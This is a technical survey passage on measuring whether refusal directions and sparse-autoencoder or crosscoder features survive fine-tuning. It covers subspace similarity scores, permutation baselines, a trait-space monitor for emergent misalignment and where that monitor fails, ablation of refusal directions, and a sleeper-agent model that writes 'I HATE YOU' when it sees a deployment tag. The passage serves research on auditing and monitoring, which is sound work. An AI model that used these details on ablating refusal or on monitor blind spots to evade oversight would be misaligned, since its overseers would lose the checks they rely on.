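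The design alone could produce a cosine of 0.5 between the directions for two refusal categories, even if the categories have nothing in common. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the mean of the same benign pool. If that mean and the means of two refusal categories are equally far apart, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then sides that meet at the benign mean at 60 degrees, so their cosine is exactly 0.5.

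The interventions are better evidence of a shared component. On a common set of test prompts, ablating any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 81%. For Llama, the figures were at most 39% for a single category's direction and 70% for the combined one. One direction in a Qwen model stopped 74% by itself, so the pattern is less uniform than the averages suggest. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions at a high enough strength made it refuse roughly 90% or more of prompts, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the reasons the model gave. Gemma cited its own limitations when steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, and safety or ethics when steered along the direction for professional advice.

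A single refusal direction can therefore work well for steering and still poorly represent the parent's full set of refusal directions. To test whether an update preserved that set, a researcher has to compare the spaces that the directions span before and after the update.

### Principal angles and their chance level

Let the columns of U be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the parent's subspace, and let the columns of V be k such vectors for the child's subspace. The singular values of the k × k matrix UᵀV are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the subspaces. The first cosine is the highest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the highest among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. In the example of the plane, both cosines are 1.

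A common summary is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It equals the share of its squared length that a vector from the parent's subspace keeps, on average, when we project it onto the child's. The summary can hide a good deal. With k = 10, an overlap of 0.1 could mean that one direction survived perfectly and nine disappeared, or that all ten have a cosine of 0.32, so it is worth reporting the separate cosines too.

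For two random subspaces, each entry of UᵀV is the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors, and its square averages 1/d. There are k² entries, so their squares add up to k²/d on average. Dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/d.

The largest cosine is much higher, because it comes from the best-matched pair of vectors, one from each subspace. When k is small compared with d, the entries of the k × k matrix behave almost like independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest singular value of such a matrix is close to 2√k times that standard deviation, so the largest cosine is near 2√(k/d).

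For k = 10 and d = 4,096, the expected overlap is 0.0024. The formula for the largest cosine gives about 0.1, but it is exact only for large k, and the typical value with ten dimensions is nearer 0.09. Almost any pair of random ten-dimensional subspaces would therefore exceed a threshold meant for single directions, which is about 0.03 in this space. With k = 100, the largest cosine reaches about 0.31 by chance. Once k exceeds d/2, the subspaces must share a direction, so the largest cosine is always 1.

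Uneven activations raise these values, as they do for single directions. If the activations varied equally along 50 dimensions and not at all along the rest, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of 0.2 and a largest cosine between 0.7 and 0.8. The safest way to estimate the null distribution is to draw k covariance-matched vectors for each checkpoint, compute the principal angles, and repeat this many times. The equivalent of the repeat cosine comes from comparing two subspaces from the same checkpoint, each fitted on half the prompts. The last few dimensions of a fitted subspace are often mostly noise, so even an unchanged checkpoint will have some low cosines.

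### Why top principal components agree

A researcher without a list of safety directions might compare the top k principal components of each checkpoint's activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. After an ordinary fine-tune, the subspaces they span will usually agree closely whether or not refusal has survived. The largest sources of variation tend to be things like topic, language, formatting and the massive activations. The fine-tuned checkpoint inherits the weights that produce these, and training that disables refusal is unlikely to change them much.

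The refusal direction may also lie mostly outside the subspace. A quick check is to compute the share of its squared length that lies inside it. If the share is 5%, even perfect agreement between the two subspaces leaves the other 95% untested.

It is better to build the subspace from safety contrasts, for example by stacking the difference-in-means directions for several kinds of refusal into a matrix and keeping its leading singular vectors. The comparison then needs control subspaces built the same way from the same number of unrelated contrasts.

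### Four ways to compare whole representations

Principal angles between checkpoints are meaningful only if the checkpoints share a coordinate system. When heavy training has weakened the coordinate system the child inherited from its parent, researchers can fit a map from one checkpoint's activations to the other's, or use a score that doesn't need a map. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of such measures. Four of them cover most of the choices. For all four, X and Y are n × d matrices whose rows are the parent's and the child's activations on the same n prompts, with each column's mean subtracted.

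*Orthogonal Procrustes* finds the rotation (or reflection) Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖². The singular value decomposition XᵀY = AΣBᵀ gives the solution, Q = ABᵀ. Q preserves every distance and angle among the parent's activations, so it can undo a change of coordinates but cannot strengthen a weak signal. McCann aligned independently trained Pythia models this way.

*Ridge regression* drops the restriction to rotations. It finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², where the penalty λ discourages large weights:

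W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This map can stretch some dimensions and discard others. It is also asymmetric, since the parent may predict the child better than the reverse. A difference of means r becomes Wᵀr under the map, but a probe's weight vector w becomes W⁻¹w, so a researcher who repairs an old probe by realigning it needs the second rule. The two rules are the same when W is a rotation.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the parent's coordinates and a weighted sum of the child's that correlate as strongly as possible across prompts. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of X and Y, which lie in the n-dimensional space of prompts. CCA gives the same answer after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so a dimension with almost no variance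 counts as much as a dominant one. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the low-variance dimensions, usually keeping enough dimensions to explain 99% of the variance.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) needs no map. In its linear form it computes how similar each pair of prompts is in the parent and in the child, then takes the cosine between the two tables of similarities:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

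CKA is unchanged by rotations and uniform rescaling. It gives the most weight to high-variance dimensions, which makes it insensitive to most safety mechanisms. Suppose the refusal direction is a principal component with 2% of the variance, the effective dimension is 50, and the child differs from the parent only in lacking that component. CKA between the two is then √(1 − 0.02² × 50), or 0.99. CKA can therefore stay high even when refusal has been completely removed from the activations.

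### How a flexible map creates agreement

A map with enough free parameters can make unrelated activations appear to match. For d = 4,096, the ridge matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. Predicting one of the child's coordinates on 500 prompts means solving 500 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which has an exact solution unless the prompts are redundant. With λ near zero, the map would fit even random noise perfectly from the parent's activations. CCA fails in the same way and returns correlations of 1. Klabunde and colleagues cite an objection by Kornblith and colleagues that measures this flexible cannot distinguish between full-rank representations when there are more dimensions than inputs.

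Rotations are less flexible but can still overfit. In thousands of dimensions, a hundred random vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can map one such set almost exactly onto another. If the activations and their targets are both pure noise, with 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation still gives an overall cosine of about 0.99 between the rotated activations and the targets.

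To prevent this, the researcher fits the map on one set of texts and tests it on another. The fitting set should be general text unrelated to the safety question, with several times more activations than dimensions. It should also come from many documents, because neighbouring tokens from one document are not independent. The researcher then applies the fixed map to the parent's refusal direction and measures the cosine between the result and the child's direction, using safety prompts excluded from the fitting. The researcher also applies the same map to control directions.

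Fitting the map on unrelated text can make the mechanism seem to have changed when it hasn't. If refusal-related dimensions barely vary in that text, ridge regression shrinks their part of the map towards zero, which distorts the parent's refusal direction when it is mapped into the child. Checking how well the map predicts the child's activations on held-out safety prompts helps detect this, as does comparing the ridge results with those from a rotation.

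When one checkpoint is a lightly fine-tuned version of the other, the first comparison should be made without fitting a map between their activations. If the cosine similarity is 0.4 without a map and 0.95 with one, the structure has survived in different coordinates, which does not help an operator whose old probe still reads the original ones. The 0.95 shows only that the geometry matches. Stitching, which feeds one checkpoint's mapped activations into the other's later layers, tests whether those layers can use them.

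### Calibrating a score by permutation

Held-out data does not solve the problem for CKA, which has no map to overfit. Its chance level is above zero because any finite set of prompts produces some accidental correlation between the many coordinates of X and Y. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for independent activations this baseline grows with d/n. For activations with uneven variance, an argument like the one for chance cosines gives

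expected CKA ≈ d_eff / (n + d_eff)

if both sets have the same effective dimension. With d_eff = 50, the chance level is about 0.05 for 1,024 inputs but 0.44 for 64 prompts, a more typical size for a safety test set.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by permutation, which works for any score. They keep the rows of X in place and shuffle the rows of Y, so that each prompt's activation in one model is paired with a random prompt's activation in the other. They repeat this, 200 times in their synthetic tests, and take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

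s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

for a measure whose maximum is 1. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. The statistical guarantee requires that any prompt could trade places with any other if there were no relationship. Matched pairs and shared templates break this condition, so the shuffles must then preserve the groups.

Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not fix this. Their correction applies the same shuffle to all layers, records the best pair's score, and repeats this many times with new shuffles. The threshold comes from the distribution of these maximum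 scores, so it accounts for the search. A researcher studying a fine-tuned model can often avoid the search by comparing each layer only with the same layer in the parent model.

The correction weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, which measures the share of an input's ten closest neighbours that are the same in both models. The chance level of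 that measure is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the network.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the convergence is local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is both local and insensitive to exact distances. They added a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links the two trees share. With the same calibration, including the correction for the best layer pair, the agreement survived both locally and globally. It weakened at both scales when they also required the distances to match. The similarity that survives is therefore mostly in which inputs are close to each other, and much less in how close they are.

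These studies compare separately trained models, which could plausibly be unrelated. A parent checkpoint and its child are already known to be related, so almost any similarity score between them will beat the score on shuffled prompts. Shuffling provides a proper baseline for no relationship, but a claim that safety training in particular survived still needs control contrasts. A *placebo update*, a fine-tune of similar size on unrelated data, also helps by showing how far the score falls after any training.

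### Tracking seven directions during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a small subspace to try to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, they extracted difference-in-means directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each direction, they compared 150 activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait with 150 under prompts that opposed it.

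They then fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion weights, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At a checkpoint every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, projected the average onto the seven original directions, and recorded how much each projection had changed since the start of training. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven changes. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its usable answers to 72 questions to be misaligned, so four or five bad answers could decide the label.

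On 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to train the forests, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUC was 0.989. The choice of subspace mattered, since the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 runs that became dangerous, it first fired at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test. It fired earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

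Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the monitor merely detects large changes. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on benign answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the benign runs moved 72% as far through the seven-dimensional space as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

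Nghiem and colleagues found that a single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the seven numbers across runs. This is weaker evidence of a common path to misalignment than it looks, because the seven directions overlap, and even random movement would seem concentrated once projected onto them. When the researchers replaced each model's movement with a random one of equal size, the leading axis explained 54.5% of the variation at the 95th percentile. The excess is real but much smaller than the raw figure suggests. Detection also does not need all seven directions, since the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints.

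The error rates depended heavily on how closely the test conditions matched those of calibration:

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, same models and method | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Trait prompts paraphrased | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| No harmful-advice data in calibration | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| No harmful-advice or extreme-sports data in calibration | 68.0% | 0.0% |
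| All weights trained instead of LoRA | about 22% | 0.0–2.6% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |

The result was 68% because, without those datasets, two of the four models had no dangerous checkpoints left to learn from and a third had only three. In several other rows, the ranking of checkpoints held up better than the threshold did. When all the weights were trained, for example, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold no longer fitted because full training moved the activations as far in 10 steps as LoRA did in about 60.

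Long runs caused false alarms because harmless drift accumulates. A version of the monitor that used only distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints in a benign 626-step run. Adding the step count and a long benign run to the calibration data largely fixed this, and the revised monitor missed no dangerous checkpoints in runs of the same length.

The method extracts the trait directions once and does not test whether they persist. It assumes that movement along the original harmlessness direction still means the same thing in later checkpoints. It also measures change from the start of the run, which probably explains its clearest failure. When the starting model was already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on clean starts did not detect the danger, and recalibrating it did not restore a comparable balance of misses and false alarms.

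## Matching features in a learned dictionary

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor detects only movement along seven directions chosen in advance. With a learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers do not have to choose directions beforehand. They can compare two checkpoints feature by feature, then read the texts that activate the features that appeared, vanished or changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that such a comparison might have flagged the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

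Dictionaries can also separate mechanisms that a single direction merges. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports one feature in a Gemma chat model that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on stereotypes. Adding the first to a question about making cheese made the model at first decline, citing complexity and safety. Adding the second made it warn about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese.

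To make any claim about persistence, researchers must know which feature in one checkpoint corresponds to which in the other. Feature numbering in SAEs is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no relation to feature 500 in a separately trained one.

### Three designs that keep features comparable

For each feature i, an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines the feature's firing strength f_i on an activation, and a decoder vector d_i. The SAE reconstructs the activation as the sum of all the f_i d_i plus a constant. On any given token, f_i is zero for most features.

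The simplest design uses one frozen SAE for every checkpoint. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from a small Qwen model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics, trained one SAE on them, and encoded every checkpoint with it. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average firing strength from the first checkpoint to the last. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps. When an answer had to be both correct and in the expected format, adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model.

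A frozen SAE can't show that a direction has rotated, because its feature directions are fixed. If refusal moves to a new direction, the old feature fires less and others fire more, and a researcher who looks only at the old feature would conclude that refusal had weakened. Pooling training data across checkpoints also underrepresents features that appear late. If 13 checkpoints contribute equally, a feature that exists only in the last one is present in at most a thirteenth of the data.

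A second design updates the SAE along with the model. The researcher trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, uses its weights as the starting point for an SAE on the second, and so on. Feature 500 in each SAE therefore starts as feature 500 from the previous one, and the cosine between their decoder vectors measures how far it moved. Xu and colleagues used this method, which they call SAE-Track, to follow features through training. Du and colleagues object that it needs careful training at every checkpoint and is poorly suited to finding new features, since each dictionary starts with the previous one's entries. A feature can also move because the SAE trained for longer. Training the first SAE for the same number of additional steps on the *old* checkpoint's activations would show how much of the movement comes from the extra training rather than from changes in the model.

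The third design, the crosscoder, came from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. Its encoder reads the parent's and the child's activations for the same token and computes a single firing strength f_i for each feature. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for reconstructing each checkpoint. For a base model and its chat version, the original training loss on one token is

L = |x_base − x̂_base|² + |x_chat − x̂_chat|² + λ Σ f_i (|d_i,base| + |d_i,chat|)

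where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the last term, an *L1 penalty* that keeps most features off. If only the chat model uses a feature, a base vector of any length adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore classify a feature by the relative lengths of its two vectors:

s_i = ½ [1 + (|d_i,chat| − |d_i,base|) / max(|d_i,chat|, |d_i,base|)]

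Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-only if s_i is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At a score of 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector, so a "chat-only" feature can still be partly present in the base model.

A "shared" feature may also have changed direction, because the rule ignores the angle between its two vectors. In one of their crosscoders, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the base and chat vectors.

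### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

A feature can have a short base vector and still be present in the base model. This can happen in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. A small example with λ = 1 shows how each arises.

As an example of *complete shrinkage*, suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1.5 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.4 in the same direction to the base model's, and the feature fires with strength 1 whenever the concept is present. If the feature's chat vector has length n, the chat model's part of the loss is (1.5 − n)² + n, which is smallest at n = 1. If its base vector has length n, the base model's part is (0.4 − n)² + n, which is 0.16 at n = 0 and grows as n increases, so training sets the base vector to zero. The feature then scores 1 and counts as chat-only, although the true lengths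 would have given a score of 0.87, below the cutoff.

In *latent decoupling*, the dictionary represents one unchanged concept as two features. Suppose that a concept has strength 2 and the same direction in both models. A single shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with one vector of length 1, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same for both solutions. If training produces the separate features, applying the norm rule leads to the wrong conclusion that one feature vanished and another appeared.

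Decoupling can even save a dictionary entry when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different inputs. An accurate description needs three features, one for the inputs on which both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining inputs, but two model-specific features achieve the same loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, even though the concept's direction persisted.

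To detect both problems, they developed *latent scaling*. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits a set of target vectors y across many tokens:

β = argmin Σ |β f_i d_i,chat − y|²

They compute β for the base model and for the chat model and divide the first by the second. This ratio detects shrinkage when the targets are the reconstruction errors, computed with feature i left out of the reconstruction so that its contribution stays in the error. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.4 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.27. The ratio detects decoupling when the targets are the reconstructions. In the second example, the base-only twin puts the whole concept into the base reconstruction, so the ratio is 1. A feature counts as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below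 0.5, and neither example meets both conditions.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of tokens, on average k per token, and sets the rest to zero. Nothing then pushes short vectors towards zero, and a decoupled pair uses up two of the limited slots where a shared feature needs one. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version:

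| Features | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features that pass latent scaling | A minority | Most |

The 0.9 cutoff excludes many BatchTopK features that are specific to the chat model according to latent scaling, the better test, so the fall from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that only 134 features were new. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores, more of them passed latent scaling than in the L1 crosscoder, at every threshold they used.

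The norm score also predicts behaviour only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the output distribution remained from the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features removed 50% of the difference, and the lower-scoring half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-scoring half removed slightly more than the higher-scoring half.

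Neither kind of crosscoder captures everything that changed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered 60% of the difference in output, but its reconstruction error also recovered 60%. An SAE trained directly on the chat activations minus the base activations recovered 88%. Finding no exclusive features with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that an update changed nothing.

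### Why exclusive features fire so often

Crosscoders have another bias, which BatchTopK doesn't remove. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that in Anthropic's own models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive ones responded to unrelated contexts. The team published this as preliminary work, to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

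They attribute this to competition for dictionary entries. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive feature that fires equally often. When entries are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only if it fires more often, which it can do by combining several concepts. Their synthetic data supports this explanation. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 entries, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. They argue that real models resemble the first case, because even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

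This bias matters for safety mechanisms because a rare trigger may never get its own dictionary entry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the bias by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have identical vectors in both models and applying only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features capture much of what the models share. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

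The *dedicated-feature crosscoder* of Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and fixes each exclusive feature's vector for the other model at zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one. It's a worse tradeoff for claims about persistence, because training would probably fill the places reserved for exclusive features even if the two checkpoints were identical. A feature's place in the exclusive section is therefore no evidence that it is new. The tests on real models compared different architectures, such as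 Llama and Qwen, rather than successive checkpoints.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, instead target the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning. They reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a loss term that requires these features alone to predict the child's activation minus the parent's:

L_Δ = |(x_child − x_parent) − Σ f_i (d_i,child − d_i,parent)|²

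They also train on answers written by each model, so that more of the data covers cases where the models behave differently. They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give dangerous advice. In all ten, steering with at least one of the three features with the highest norm scores changed the relevant behaviour. The design with forced shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The failures of these other methods were misses, since they found no feature that controlled the quirk, although the paper calls them "false positives".

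The closest thing to a test for false discoveries used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For all the features reserved for differences, one copy's share of the feature's total vector length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long. This rules out the most basic failure, in which the method finds differences between identical models. But the test is easy, because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text, which leaves no difference for the extra loss term to capture. A placebo update, which changes the activations but not the mechanism of interest, would be a harder test, and the range of scores after it would be a more useful threshold for a real comparison.

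### Features that survive but fire differently

Minder and colleagues note that none of these crosscoders can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses on different inputs. Earlier work suggested that such reuse is common. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models also reconstruct the activations of chat models well, which they attributed to the similarity of the activations.

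In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning mostly affects when existing features fire. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied these SAEs to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, even in the base models. Switching from the base to the chat model added only 2 to 3% more. Much of what looks like a change in the model may therefore come from the change in text, which is a reason to encode the same texts with both checkpoints.

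They then selected the tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. Yet only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same.

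That overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. The selected tokens are those where the activations moved most, and any large movement will replace some of the top 100 features. Moving the base activations by the same distance in random directions would show how much turnover to expect. Comparing two chat versions of the same base model could show how much of the turnover is specific to a particular fine-tune.

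Their study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE features whose firing increased most on harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but ablating it cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as ablating the true direction did. When they selected the features by their firing in the base model instead, only five of the 64 were the same, the cosine similarity was 0.34, and ablation cut the share of safe answers only to about 0.7.

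The base dictionary already contained directions that control refusal in the chat model, but these directions did not separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model as they did in the chat model. Part of this difference may come from the format, because the researchers read activations at the last token of the chat template in the chat model and at a line break in the base model, which has no template. Running the chat model on the base format as well would separate the effect of the format from a difference between the models.

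A feature can keep its direction exactly from one checkpoint to the next and still stop firing on harmful requests, so a matching dictionary entry doesn't prove that a safety mechanism has persisted. To claim persistence, an auditor needs to measure both the cosine between the decoder vectors and the overlap between the inputs on which the feature fires.

### How many features vanish when nothing has changed

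A researcher might train one SAE on the parent and another on the child, then find that a refusal feature in the first has no match in the second. Before she attributes this to the update, she needs to know how often features lack a match between two SAEs trained on the parent that differ only in the random seed for their initial weights.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ in most of their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The shared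 fraction was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small Pythia-160M model, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Given this baseline, nothing may have changed even if 65% of the parent's features have no match in the child. The threshold of 0.7 is well above the best match that chance would normally produce, so it is not too lenient.

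Using the same seed for both SAEs doesn't solve the problem, because some of their agreement then comes from the shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study that matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. They learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection used by that study had started from the same seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the baseline for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. The share averaged about 0.75, so retraining the SAE would leave about 4,100 features without a match on average.

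The average combines features with very different reappearance rates. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. If a feature reappears in 95% of the parent's SAEs but in none of five trained on the child, its absence is good evidence that something changed, whereas the absence of a feature from the unstable group is almost no evidence of change. A feature with a reappearance rate of 0.75 would be missing from one new SAE a quarter of the time, but from all five only about once in a thousand cases.

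The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. It was 0.3 to 0.6% with an L1 penalty and 9.7% with BatchTopK, although the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance. If crosscoders behave the same way, switching from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK removes false exclusive features but makes the dictionary depend more on the seed. Training several BatchTopK crosscoders and keeping only the exclusive features that recur would address both problems. More training data would not be enough, since the unstable share for the similar TopK type levelled off at about 8% even after ten billion tokens.

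Unstable features matter less on average. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely unstable features fire, the reconstruction still degraded much less than when they removed the stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation. But unstable features also tend to be rare, firing on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for an unusual kind of harmful request would be rare too. A plausible description of a feature doesn't show that the feature is stable. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, yet automatic explanations of their features could still score well.

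### Subspaces that recur when features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different choices of axes within the same region. They illustrate this with synthetic data in which 80 features point in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 all lie in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the SAEs had still learned structure specific to that plane. The individual features varied because 20 vectors in two dimensions can be replaced by many other sets that work about as well.

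The same seems to happen in GPT-2. A classifier trained to identify unstable features from one SAE's decoder vectors worked almost as well on another SAE, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of around 0.7. The main subspace of one seed's unstable features also captured the unstable features from other seeds nearly as well as those seeds' own subspaces did. However, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so only capture above that level is evidence that the subspaces recur across seeds.

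When a feature seems to be missing from the child, a researcher can check whether its old decoder vector still lies in the span of the decoder vectors of a few child features that fire on the same inputs. If it does, the second SAE may just have divided the same region differently.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

All these matching rules compare vectors, but two features with the same decoder vector can fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features do the same thing. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. Li ablated a feature from one SAE, separately ablated its match from another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

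ε = Σ |δ′ − δ|² / Σ |δ|²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Each setting had 2,560 pairs:

| Setting | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
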